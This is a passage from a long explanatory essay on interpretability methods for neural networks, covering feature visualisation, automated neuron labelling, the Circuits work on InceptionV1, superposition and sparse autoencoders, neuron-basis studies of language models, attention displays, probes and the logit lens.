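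Most developers have no reason to do this, so Geirhos and colleagues also tested an unaltered InceptionV1. They generated an image for each category and compared its activations with those from photographs of the same category. In the first two-thirds of the layers, activations from a generated cat resembled those from cat photographs only about as much as activations from photographs of unrelated things did. The similarity rose only in the last third. A generated cat may therefore contain the right high-level features but activate the earlier layers unnaturally. The test covered only output neurons, whose intended meaning is known, and it is less clear how badly images for neurons in the middle of the network would do.

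A more basic problem is that a maximum reveals little about the rest of a function. Consider two neurons with one input between 0 and 1:

f(x) = x¹⁰
g(x) = 1 − (1 − x)¹⁰

The functions f and g both output 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1, so feature visualisation gives the same result for both. But at x = 0.5, f outputs about 0.001 and g about 0.999. Geirhos and colleagues proved that, for neural networks in general, knowing which inputs produce the highest and lowest activations doesn't guarantee a correct prediction of whether another input's activation will be closer to the highest or the lowest.

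The theorem is about guarantees, and people in the experiments did predict better than chance. Geirhos and colleagues recommended feature visualisation for exploring a network but not for confirming a hypothesis, and advised researchers to combine it with photographs and other methods. The baseball experiment fits that advice. A list of the photographs that excite a neuron most has the same weakness, although a researcher can easily add photographs that excite it only moderately.

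### Labels written by language models

No one could inspect every neuron in a large language model by hand. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 to label all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2:

1. GPT-4 reads passages of text along with the neuron's activation on each token, and writes a short explanation.
2. GPT-4 reads only the explanation and predicts the neuron's activation on each token of some text.
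3. A program computes the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

A score of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly in proportion to the real activations, and 0 means no linear relationship. OpenAI reported scores of at least 0.8 for just over 1,000 neurons, roughly one in 300, most of which weren't very interesting. The vast majority of explanations scored poorly, and GPT-4 still wrote worse explanations than people did. According to Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability*, the average score in one layer was 0.147 for single neurons but 0.718 for combinations of neurons that the researchers had optimised. Scores also dropped steeply as the model under study grew.

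Even a high-scoring explanation may not show what a neuron does in the network. OpenAI gave the example of a neuron that activates on full stops, which might cause later layers to start the next word with a capital letter or might help to count sentences. "Activates on full stops" would be a good explanation in both cases. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested the GPT-4 explanations more strictly. One test checked whether a neuron activated on all texts about the stated concept and no others, and another checked whether changing the neuron affected how the model used that concept. Even the explanations given with the most confidence had high error rates, and changing the neurons had little or no effect on how the model used the stated concepts.

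By 2026 researchers had improved the labelling methods for vision models too. *LINE* (2026) has a language model repeatedly revise a neuron's label, and reports better results than any earlier method. The final label may still capture only one meaning of a polysemantic neuron, and labelling many neurons remains expensive. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) tests whether contrasting examples help a model write better labels, including for a network that classifies skin lesions.

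Scoring the labels is still a problem. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) re-examined 400 of the GPT-2 neurons and found that GPT-4's predictions scored 0.160 on average. A rule that predicted higher activations for the first five passages in each file scored 0.227, because OpenAI had listed the most strongly activating passages first. The rule used neither the explanation nor the words in the passages, though Chen found it after looking at the data.

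Many newer projects label features from sparse autoencoders instead of single neurons, and often test the labels with a method called fuzzing. A language model reads a label and some text with certain tokens marked, and decides whether the marked tokens fit the label. Chen found that, across 500 features, the wrong examples usually had more marks than the right ones. A rule that only counted marks, and was given the number in the wrong examples, reached an accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models and 0.5 for guessing.

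Chen didn't find that the language models were using this shortcut, or that published rankings of labels were wrong. In a separate test on 49 features, Chen removed clues about where the strongest activation was and asked a model to predict activations from the labels. The average correlation was 0.331 with the correct labels and 0.013 when the labels were shuffled among features. The labels contained information about the features, but far too little to predict their activations accurately.

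## Could anyone read an algorithm from a network's weights?

A network's weights specify how it calculates each neuron's response. A picture of what excites a neuron doesn't show this calculation. In 2020 and 2021, a group of researchers, mostly at OpenAI, tried to read it from the weights. They published their results in a series of articles called the Circuits thread, and came to understand one small part of InceptionV1 well enough to rebuild it by hand.

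A weight means little until someone knows what the neurons at both ends of it respond to. Suppose one neuron responds to car windows and another to wheels, and a neuron in the next layer computes:

car = max(0, window above + wheel below − 1.5)

If the window and wheel activations can only be 0 or 1, the car neuron outputs 0.5 when both are present and 0 otherwise. Changing the constant from −1.5 to −0.5 lets either a window or a wheel activate the neuron on its own. Attribution scores would split the credit equally in both versions, as they did for the lamp's two switches, but anyone who reads the constant can tell the versions apart.

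The reader also needs to know how strongly the neurons activate on real images. If a very clear window could raise the window neuron's activation to 2, the original car neuron would output 0.5 even if the image contained no wheel.

### Three speculative claims

Olah and colleagues opened the series with three claims that they called speculative:

- **Features:** the basic units of a neural network are features, which correspond to directions. A direction is a weighted combination of the neurons in one layer, and is often just a single neuron.
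- **Circuits:** weights connect features into circuits, which people can study rigorously and understand.
- **Universality:** similar features and circuits form in different networks trained on different tasks.

They stated the claims strongly on purpose, knowing that some might be false, and compared them to three claims about cells that the biologist Theodor Schwann made in 1839. Biologists still accept two of them, but the third, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong.

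The evidence for universality was the weakest, and Olah and colleagues called it anecdotal. They had seen two kinds of early-layer feature in AlexNet, VGG19 and a residual network as well as in InceptionV1, and also in networks trained on photographs of scenes (Places365) instead of ImageNet. But neurons in two networks can be highly correlated without detecting the same thing. One might detect fur texture and the other dogs' bodies. A proper test, which the group had not done, would identify the same features across several layers of many networks and then check that similar weights connect them.

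In the 2020 talk *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah noted that some networks trained to play Atari games seemed largely not to learn meaningful features. This was some evidence against a broad version of the claims about features.

### How the curve detectors work

The group's most thorough work concerned ten neurons in an early layer of InceptionV1. Each responds to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of about 60 pixels, and each prefers a different orientation. Olah and colleagues gave seven kinds of evidence that these neurons detect curves:

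1. Feature visualisation produces images of curves.
2. The ImageNet photographs that excite a neuron strongly contain curves in the expected orientation. Those that excite it moderately contain flatter or slightly rotated ones.
3. Artificial curves excite a neuron only near its preferred orientation, and straight lines and sharp corners don't excite it strongly.
4. When someone gradually rotates a photograph that excites one neuron, its activation fades and the neuron for the next orientation takes over.
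5. The weights leading into a neuron describe a sensible way to detect curves.
6. The later neurons that use its output respond to circles, spirals and other curved shapes.
7. Neurons with weights set by hand, following the same design, behave much like the originals.

One member of the group also sorted more than 800 image patches by hand without seeing the activations. Patches that strongly excited the neuron nearly always contained curves, but weak activations were far more common and harder to explain. Clear and imperfect curves together accounted for 55% of the neuron's average output. The group attributed the rest to labelling errors and noisy images, and found faint curves in many patches that had seemed to have none.

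The previous layer contains simpler curve detectors. A 5-by-5 grid of weights, one for each position, connects each earlier detector to each later one. If the two neurons respond most to the same orientation, the large positive weights in the grid form a curve, with weights near or below zero around them. The later neuron therefore activates when the earlier one detects a matching piece of curve at many points along an arc. If the two respond most to opposite orientations, the weights along the arc are negative.

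Suppose, using invented numbers, that five positions lie on the arc, each with a weight of 1, and that the constant is −3. A full curve that activates the earlier neuron at all five positions gives 5 − 3 = 2. A straight line that matches at only one position gives 1 − 3 = −2, so the later neuron outputs 0. A curve facing the other way activates neurons with negative weights, so the output is again 0.

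The pattern of weights rotates with the preferred orientation, so anyone who understands one of the ten circuits understands most of the other nine. This account is slightly simplified, because InceptionV1 performs the step in two stages with a cut-off at zero in between, and Olah and colleagues ignored the cut-off when they multiplied the two sets of weights together.

Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) built their own curve detectors in *Curve Circuits* to check their account. A small Python program set the weights of hundreds of neurons across five layers, as Olah explained in the talk. The artificial neurons responded to drawn curves much as the learned ones did across a range of sizes and orientations, but they were less robust to changes in colour and texture.

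This is the project's best evidence, because a vague or mistaken account of the algorithm would not have produced working curve detectors. It shows that the algorithm is enough to detect curves, but not that the original neurons do nothing else. Olah and colleagues accepted that rare images might activate them for some other reason. The group also spent months on the curve detectors, after expecting to spend a week.

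People expect a vision network to detect curves, so researchers might find curve detectors simply because they were looking for them. High–low frequency detectors are a useful check on this because nobody in the group had thought to look for them. These neurons respond to fine detail on one side and a smooth area on the other, which seems to help the network find the edge of an object in front of a blurred background. Olah and colleagues reported that all seven kinds of evidence could be adapted to these neurons.

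### A dog's head from either side

A circuit for detecting dogs' heads runs through four layers of InceptionV1. ImageNet includes about a hundred breeds of dog, so the network has many neurons for parts of dogs. Some of them form two mirrored pathways, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right, that inhibit each other. Later neurons combine the two and respond to a head facing either way.

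A stripped-down version shows why the inhibition matters. Let L and R be the evidence for a left-facing and a right-facing head:

left = max(0, L − R)
right = max(0, R − L)
head = left + right

A head that clearly faces left (L = 1, R = 0) gives an output of 1, and so does one that clearly faces right. A jumble of eyes, fur and snouts that fits both directions equally (L = 1, R = 1) gives 0. A network that added L and R would give that jumble a 2, its highest score. The real circuit is less strict, because some connections bypass the two pathways.

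Olah and colleagues were surprised that training produced this design, since ignoring the positions of the parts would have been easier. The weights also depend on position as the account predicts. For example, neurons that respond to a head with a neck take input from the head detector only on the side where the head should be.

Olah also reported that when the researchers edited this circuit to remove the detector for a right-facing head and neck, the network misclassified animals that faced right.

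### Neurons with several meanings

A neuron in one of InceptionV1's later layers responds to cats' faces, cats' legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues were sure that these shared no subtle feature, because feature visualisation showed whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts separately. They called such neurons polysemantic and considered them a major challenge to the whole project.

Polysemantic neurons make weights very hard to read. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, there are 5 × 5 = 25 possible connections between meanings, but only one weight. A reader can't tell from a positive weight alone whether it is there because cats' faces are evidence for something in the next layer or because cars are.

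Olah and colleagues thought they had seen how such neurons arise. One neuron in the middle of InceptionV1 detects cars, using windows at the top of its field of view and wheels at the bottom. In the next layer they found no pure car neuron, and the car feature seemed to be spread over several neurons that mainly detected dogs. They called this superposition and suggested that it saves neurons. As long as cars and dogs rarely appear together, later layers can still distinguish the two.

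The geometry behind this idea works even with two neurons, if their activations can be negative as well as positive. Store three features as three directions, 120 degrees apart:

- car = (1, 0)
- dog = (−0.5, 0.87)
- cup = (−0.5, −0.87)

Reading a feature back means multiplying the two activations by the two numbers in its direction, adding the results, and replacing a negative total with 0. If only a car is present, the activations are (1, 0). The car then reads as 1, while the dog and the cup both come to −0.5, which becomes 0. The two neurons can store three features without error if only one is present at a time. If a car and a dog appear together, the activations add up to (0.5, 0.87), and each reads as 0.5 instead of 1. This storage method therefore works well only when few features are active at once. The gain is much larger with more neurons, because the number of nearly perpendicular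 directions grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

In 2022 researchers at Anthropic trained tiny networks on synthetic data and found that superposition can arise through ordinary training. The networks had to compress a list of features into fewer numbers and then reconstruct the list. When the features were often active, a network kept the most important ones and dropped the rest, but when each feature was rarely active, it stored more features than it had numbers to store them in, using arrangements like the one above. The experiments couldn't show how common superposition is in networks trained on photographs or text.

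### Objections to the circuits work

Many researchers doubted that neurons had the meanings the group gave them. A neuron labelled "dog head" might instead detect snouts, or a kind of fur found only on heads. Olah raised this possibility in the talk and answered it with feature visualisations that showed snout, eyes and fur arranged as a head. That answer looks weaker now that Geirhos and colleagues have shown that generated images can activate a network's earlier layers in ways that natural images don't. Editing the circuit is better evidence, because it tests a prediction that can fail. Some labels are still a matter of judgement. The group described one neuron that seemed to detect upward-facing curves until they noticed that it responded to the rims of cups and pans.

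Another difficulty is that every circuit diagram shows the large weights and leaves out a long tail of small ones, thousands of which might together matter a great deal. Olah and colleagues admitted that they didn't understand many of the small weights leading into the curve detectors.

*Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks* describes pruning a network down to the connections that matter for one category, then measuring how well the remaining circuit does the job of the original output neuron. A median of 5.0% of the connections was enough to reach 85% of the unpruned network's score, which is somewhat reassuring. But with about 13.3% of the connections left, the typical circuit reached 188% of that score. The paper suggests that the full network uses inhibition to settle conflicts between competing categories. If so, the pruned circuit detects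 its category well but doesn't fully explain what the network does, because it leaves out the inhibition.

The published circuits were also hand-picked. The group had studied thousands of InceptionV1's neurons but published detailed circuits for only a few, and it based its account of superposition on a single example.

It was also unclear whether the approach would carry over to residual networks, which include transformers. In a residual network, each layer adds its output to a running total, the residual stream, and later layers take their input from that total. The total is a list of numbers, and a feature in it need not correspond to any single number. The curve detectors found in a residual network partly answered the question, but they came from an early layer of a vision model.

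### Sparse autoencoders

If superposition hides features in combinations of neurons, a second network might recover them. A sparse autoencoder takes the activations a from one layer and turns them into a longer list of features f, then tries to rebuild a from f:

f = max(0, W·a + b)
rebuilt a = V·f + c

W, V, b and c are learned numbers. Training minimises the error plus a penalty on active features:

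‖a − rebuilt a‖² + λ · (f₁ + f₂ + …)

The penalty pushes the autoencoder to reconstruct each set of activations from few features, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the example with three features in two neurons, an autoencoder could learn the three directions, so a car would appear as one active feature. In 2023, two groups applied the method to language models and found features that were easier to interpret than single neurons.

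In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) applied the method to the network where the problem had first come up. The ten curve detectors of 2020 left gaps in the orientations they covered. The autoencoders found curve detectors that filled gaps and that nobody had noticed by looking at individual neurons. They also split some polysemantic neurons into simpler features. This supports the claim that features are directions, and shows that even the best-studied family of neurons in InceptionV1 was incomplete.

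However, an autoencoder only approximates the network, sometimes poorly. Bushnaq (2024) estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that inserting one of the best autoencoders into a language model usually made its predictions as bad as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Tracing a circuit means inserting autoencoders at several layers, which may make the predictions even worse. Other researchers trained autoencoders on transformers with random weights, much as Adebayo and colleagues had tested saliency maps on randomized networks, and concluded that the usual summary scores often can't establish whether an autoencoder has found anything the network learned.

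In 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported disappointing results from using sparse autoencoders to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. A simple linear probe trained directly on the activations worked better on new kinds of prompt than classifiers built from autoencoder features, and the team made sparse autoencoders a lower priority. The result removed one of the main practical reasons for accepting the approximation, but it doesn't show that the features were wrong, since a probe can detect harmful prompts without explaining anything about the model.

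### The return to single neurons

By 2026 several groups were asking whether researchers had given up on neurons too early. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that a language model's ordinary neurons were as sparse a set of features as a sparse autoencoder's, then traced circuits through the neurons directly, without a second network.

The strongest challenge came from one of the people who had proposed superposition. Cammarata withdrew the example of the car feature hidden among dog neurons in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026). Cammarata and Chris Olah had found that circuit in 2019 and assumed that later neurons recovered "car" from the combination, but re-examination showed that none did. Cammarata never saw another circuit of this kind and knows of none published by others.

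Cammarata also reinterpreted the neuron that responds to cats and cars. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Cammarata now explains it as responding to a V shape common to both. This contradicts the 2020 statement that the neuron wasn't responding to anything cats and cars share.

Cammarata blames InceptionV1's confusing later layers on its architecture and on weak tools. The original group had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer. Cammarata retrained the network with newer architectural improvements, keeping the same size and training data, and judged 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. Smaller versions had coarser neurons, such as one for cars in general where a larger network had several for particular kinds of car, but they didn't mix unrelated things.

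For language models, the estimates are rougher. In preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, an openly available model, Cammarata counted each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate halves. About 90% of these halves had one main function, another 7% had two related functions, and 2–4% remained unexplained. The automated labelling project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI estimated that about 1.7% of GPT-2's neurons were interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

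Whether a neuron does one job depends largely on what counts as one job. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata sees this as a neuron branching out from its original meaning. Researchers can test that account by watching the neuron during training. Without such a history, a resourceful person can link almost any two things, which makes the claim hard to refute. Cammarata concedes that the percentages change with the threshold for weak activations and with how finely one divides meanings. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University dismissed the essay as little more than a hunch.

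A companion paper supplied more systematic tests. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied a mixture-of-experts model, whose layers contain many separate groups of neurons, or experts, with a router that sends each token to a few of them. They reported that:

- switching off the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations raised the model's loss by only 2.9%;
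- most neurons had one role, or one that mattered far more than the rest;
- a model given a neuron's written description could tell texts that activate it from random texts with 95% accuracy;
- activations simulated from the descriptions repaired 73% of the repairable damage from switching a neuron off.

The simulation result is the most impressive because it tests whether a description can stand in for the neuron, which is much harder than telling a relevant passage from a random one. The descriptions work best for strong activations, and Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons are polysemantic. One neuron responds mainly to Colorado but also, rarely, to tornadoes.

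The sparsity result came from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 models and found that, for the same 2.9% rise in loss, larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number of neurons needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even if every neuron had a clear meaning, nobody could follow a calculation with that many parts by reading it. The model that Tigges and colleagues tested also has an always-on shared expert, which they left untouched. Including it raises the share of neurons kept from about 8% to about 18%.

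The choice of text matters too. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) argued that explanations are most valuable when a model does something unexpected, and asked for tests on gibberish, malicious prompts and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself. A description that predicts a neuron's response to ordinary text might fail all of these tests.

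*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic, looked at both what activates neurons and what they add to a model's output. One neuron in a Llama model activates for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. It looks polysemantic if judged by its inputs, but in both cases it pushes the model towards the word "John". Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Changing a fact usually meant changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

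This partly resolves the disagreement, because a neuron can respond to unrelated inputs and still have one effect. The 25 tangled connections of 2020 become fewer if each neuron's output has a single meaning, though a reader of the weights still has to work out which inputs activate it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that in safety tests, single neurons steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods but were usually worse than trained classifiers at detecting harmful text.

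Superposition may still exist elsewhere in the network. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like it in the residual stream, the running total that connects the neurons, because the need for compression is greater there. Linsefors doesn't expect it in the MLP neurons, where overlapping features would create too much interference. On this view, the neurons could be readable while the residual stream is still compressed. The 2026 results are good evidence that researchers overestimated how arbitrary single neurons are, but far fewer of the results are about whole algorithms than about individual neurons.

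Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into readable parts. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey announced that the team's priorities had shifted substantially over the past year towards work likely to help with safety within about 18 months, such as detecting misaligned behaviour that doesn't show in a model's written reasoning.

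## What could the tools show about language models?

The Circuits researchers worked on a vision network, where they could compare each neuron with pictures. Researchers studying the internals of BERT or GPT-2 around 2020 mostly used other methods. They displayed attention weights, trained probes on activations, converted intermediate activations into word predictions, or changed an internal state and measured the effect on the output. Packages such as LIT and AllenNLP Interpret mainly scored how important each input word was to the prediction.

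### Displaying attention

An attention head mixes vectors from several tokens, and an attention weight is the proportion that comes from one of them. To compute the weights, the head derives two lists of numbers from each token, a query q and a key k. It then compares token i's query with every available key:

scoreᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d
αᵢⱼ = exp(scoreᵢⱼ) / (sum of exp(score) over all available tokens)

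Here d is the length of the lists. The second line, called softmax, turns the scores into proportions that add up to 1. Suppose a head processing "she" can draw only on "nurse", with a score of 2, and "doctor", with a score of 0. Their weights are then 0.88 and 0.12.

*A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model* (Vig, 2019) presented BertViz, which draws attention weights as lines between words, with thicker lines for larger weights. It can also show every head at once as thumbnails, or break a weight down into the separate products that make up q · k. The large version of BERT produces 384 attention patterns for every input, so users need some way to find the interesting ones.

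Some patterns were easy to recognise. One GPT-2 head linked each word to the word before it, and others picked out the items in a list or the parts of an acronym. Vig also gave GPT-2 the sentence "The doctor asked the nurse a question", followed by "She" or "He". GPT-2 continued the text as if "she" were the nurse and "he" were the doctor, and one head linked the pronouns to the same two people. That head was a possible source of gender bias, but Vig had not yet tested whether it affected the output.

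Hoover, Strobelt and Gehrmann (2019), in *exBERT*, warned that attention alone could mislead, and combined a display of attention with a search. The user picks a token, and exBERT finds the 50 tokens in a reference text whose internal vectors are most similar. They hid the word "escape" in "The girl ran to a local pub to escape the din of her city" and searched *The Wizard of Oz*. In an early layer, the closest matches were mostly punctuation marks and words such as "the". Verbs began to appear around layer 5 and clearly dominated in layer 6. The search also suggested that no single head in layer 5 detected the verb's direct object, "din", but that two heads together did, with some errors. Because the researchers explored this one sentence by hand, the results are more useful as a source of hypotheses than as evidence about BERT in general.

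A large attention weight doesn't guarantee a large contribution. If a head gives a weight of 0.9 to a vector of size 0.1 and a weight of 0.1 to a vector of size 10, the first vector contributes 0.09 and the second contributes 1. *A Primer in BERTology* (Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky, 2020), a survey of more than 150 studies, reported that BERT's special tokens, such as the one that marks the end of a sentence, looked less important once researchers accounted for vector size. In the upper layers, the vector at the position of "nurse" also contains information from other words, so a line to "nurse" may reflect that information instead.

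### Is attention an explanation?

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that attention weights usually don't show why a model made a prediction. They worked mainly with BiLSTMs, an older kind of network that reads a text word by word in both directions, and added a single layer of attention on top. They ran three kinds of test:

- **Comparison with other scores.** They compared the attention ranking of the words with rankings from gradients and from deleting one word at a time. On film reviews, the average rank correlation with gradients was 0.37, where 1 means identical rankings. On posts about hockey and baseball, it was only about 0.1.
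- **Shuffling.** They assigned the weights to random words 100 times and recorded the change in the output. It was often tiny, even when the original weights had been concentrated on a few words.
- **Searching for alternatives.** They looked for weights as different as possible from the originals that left the prediction almost unchanged. In one negative review, the original weights emphasised "waste" and the alternative emphasised "was". The model's output was 0.01 in both cases.

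Jain and Wallace suspected that the BiLSTM was the cause. By the time it reaches the attention layer, each word's vector can contain information about the whole text, so it may hardly matter which vectors that layer selects. In simpler models that processed each word separately, the correlation on film reviews rose to about 0.65. Some BiLSTMs were exceptions. In one that diagnosed diabetes from hospital notes, changing the attention weights did change the prediction, probably because a few words were decisive.

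Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlations convincing but objected to the search for alternative attention weights. Jain and Wallace had set the weights by hand, separately for each text, whereas a real model computes them with parameters learned together with the rest of the network. An average film review had 179 tokens, so it isn't surprising that many different sets of weights can produce the same single number. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can provide *an* explanation without being the only possible one.

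They first checked whether the models needed attention. When they gave every word equal weight, the score for classifying news articles fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. The score is F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms and equals 1 for a perfect classifier. Shuffling the weights in such a model can't reveal much, because the learned weights had little effect on the score. On the diabetes task, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706, so attention mattered more there.

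Next they trained a complete second model to make the same predictions as the first while using attention weights as different as possible, which was a fairer way to search for alternatives. On all four remaining datasets, they found models with quite different attention and about the same accuracy, though the differences in attention were less extreme than those Jain and Wallace had found.

They then tested whether the weights were useful elsewhere. They built a simple classifier that looked at each word in isolation, and told it how much weight to give each one:

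| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Review sentences | Full reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple classifier | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Model trained to differ | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights worked best on three of the four tasks and almost tied for best on anaemia, so they aren't arbitrary. This shows that they mark informative words, but not that the BiLSTM relied on those words. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that their results should make people cautious about looking for one true, faithful explanation in attention. Serrano and Smith reached a similar middle position in *Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019). They changed the attention weights in trained classifiers and found that attention was a noisy guide to importance,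 and that gradient-based rankings often predicted the effects of these changes better.

Most of this evidence came from networks with one attention layer. BERT and GPT-2 have many attention layers with other calculations in between, so information has more chances to move between positions. The case against treating a single head as an explanation is therefore probably stronger for transformers, although these experiments didn't test that.

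Researchers still use attention displays, but with more checks. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) offers attention scores as partial explanations of legal predictions and tests them by deleting the highest-scoring sentences. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examines why language models sometimes fail to follow instructions that begin "Do not". The forbidden item received almost the same share of attention when the model failed (0.011) as when it succeeded (0.012). The paper cautions that attention shows where information is routed, but not whether the model uses it.

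### Training a probe

A probe tests whether someone can read a particular kind of information from a network's activations. To probe for parts of speech, a researcher would:

1. Run sentences through a trained language model, and record the vector for each word at one layer.
2. Leave the language model unchanged, and train a small classifier to predict each word's label ("noun", "verb" and so on) from its vector.
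3. Measure the classifier's accuracy on new sentences.

The simplest probe is linear. It computes a score for each label by multiplying the numbers in the vector by learned weights and adding the results, then picks the label with the highest score. More complex probes are small neural networks.

High accuracy is hard to interpret because the probe also learns. If the vectors reveal which word is which, a probe can memorise that "dog" is usually a noun, even if the language model contains nothing about parts of speech. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe could do this way. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, so that "dog" might always count as a verb and "run" as an adjective, and trained the same kind of probe to predict these labels. Since the labels are meaningless, the probe has to memorise them.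 Selectivity is the gap between the two results:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Hewitt and Liang tested vectors from ELMo, a language model from just before BERT that used LSTMs instead of a transformer. The results for parts of speech in ELMo's first layer were:

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
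| Neural network, 1,000 hidden neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large neural probe gained 0.1 percentage points on the real task but was far better at memorising. On another task, finding the word that each word grammatically depends on, a neural probe scored 92.3%. That would look impressive on its own, but the probe scored slightly higher, 93.0%, when random behaviour replaced the real grammar.

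Selectivity can also change the conclusion about which layer matters. Linear probes were slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer (96.6%) than on its first, but their selectivity was higher, at 31.4 compared with 26.0. The first layer's slightly higher accuracy may only mean that its vectors make individual words easier to identify.

The control task has its own problems. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that it gives a word such as "love" the same label everywhere, although "love" can be a noun or a verb. The best strategy is pure memorisation, which makes the task unlike real language. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one probing method scored 74.48% on random labels, which would make it the least selective of those tested, but the paper's other evidence suggested otherwise. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020)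 proposes measuring the effort needed to extract the information, counting both the size of the probe and the amount of training data. Control tasks are still easy to run and give a useful warning when a probe can memorise so much that its accuracy is not enough evidence on its own.

Even a highly selective probe can't show whether the language model uses the information the probe detects. Rogers and colleagues described BERT heads that seemed to encode relations between an event and its participants, but disabling those heads didn't necessarily hurt BERT's performance.

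Probes are still used, partly because some tasks only require detection, as in Google DeepMind's 2025 tests on harmful prompts. Control tasks are also still used. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) applies them to check whether part-of-speech probes have just memorised words.

### The logit lens

A probe needs labelled examples and training. In August 2020, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist described a method that needs neither, in *interpreting GPT*. The largest GPT-2 represents each token as a vector of 1,600 numbers, which its 48 layers modify in turn. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by a table W, which has one row for each of the 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary. This produces a score, or logit, for every possible next token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The logit lens applies this last step early, to the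 vector h from an intermediate layer:

prediction at layer n = softmax(W · hₙ)

Suppose the vocabulary contains only "tea", with the row (1, 0), and "coffee", with the row (0, 1). If the vector halfway through the model is (1, 2), the scores are 1 and 2, and the lens shows "coffee" with a probability of 73%. If later layers change the vector to (4, 2), the final prediction is "tea", with a probability of 88%.

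The method works in GPT-2 largely because each layer adds to a running total, the residual stream, so vectors in the middle can stay in roughly the same format as those at the end. nostalgebraist ran GPT-2 on the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. The first few layers sometimes produced nonsense, but the next ones often produced plausible wrong guesses. After "GPT-3, an", these included "enormous" and "massive". After "model with 175", they included "million", though the final prediction was a comma and the correct word was "billion". By the middle layers, GPT-2's final prediction was usually already near the top of the list.

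This let researchers see a prediction form, which neither attention displays nor probes for grammar had done. nostalgebraist had expected the early layers to resemble the input and the later layers to resemble the output, but the input seemed to disappear after the first layer. Readers pointed out that the measure of similarity exaggerated this change, which was smaller under a different measure.

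Another test exposed a more serious limit. The input was a sentence about one meaning of "plasma", followed by the start of a second sentence that repeated the phrase "when people say" and stopped just before "plasma" would appear. GPT-2 correctly predicted the word, but "plasma" stayed far down the lens's list until the last few layers. To copy the word, GPT-2 must have kept some record of it in a form or place that the lens couldn't show. nostalgebraist accepted that the lens revealed only part of what the activations contained.

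The logit lens can also fail completely. nostalgebraist noted that a model could do the same calculation as GPT-2 but rotate its vectors at every layer, which would make the lens's output meaningless. According to *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), the logit lens did not produce plausible predictions for two later families of models, BLOOM and GPT-Neo. In one GPT-Neo example, its output was not interpretable before layer 21.

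The tuned lens tries to fix this by learning a translation for each layer before applying W:

prediction at layer n = softmax(W · (Aₙhₙ + cₙ))

The software adjusts Aₙ and cₙ until the prediction is as close as possible to the model's final output. The *Tuned Lens* documentation describes the result as the best prediction that can be made from that layer's vectors. This method has the same problem as probes, because a trained translator might use information that the model's later layers ignore.

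Work on new models still refers to the original lens. In 2026, articles on auditing models for hidden behaviour and on the transparency of a model called DiffusionGemma both linked to nostalgebraist's post.

### Changing an internal state

*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) returned to gender bias in GPT-2 with a stronger method, borrowed from medicine. A drug may affect a patient directly or indirectly, for example by causing headaches that lead the patient to take aspirin. In GPT-2, the intermediate step is a neuron or attention head instead of the aspirin.

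Their measure of bias compares two possible next words:

y = probability of "he" / probability of "she"

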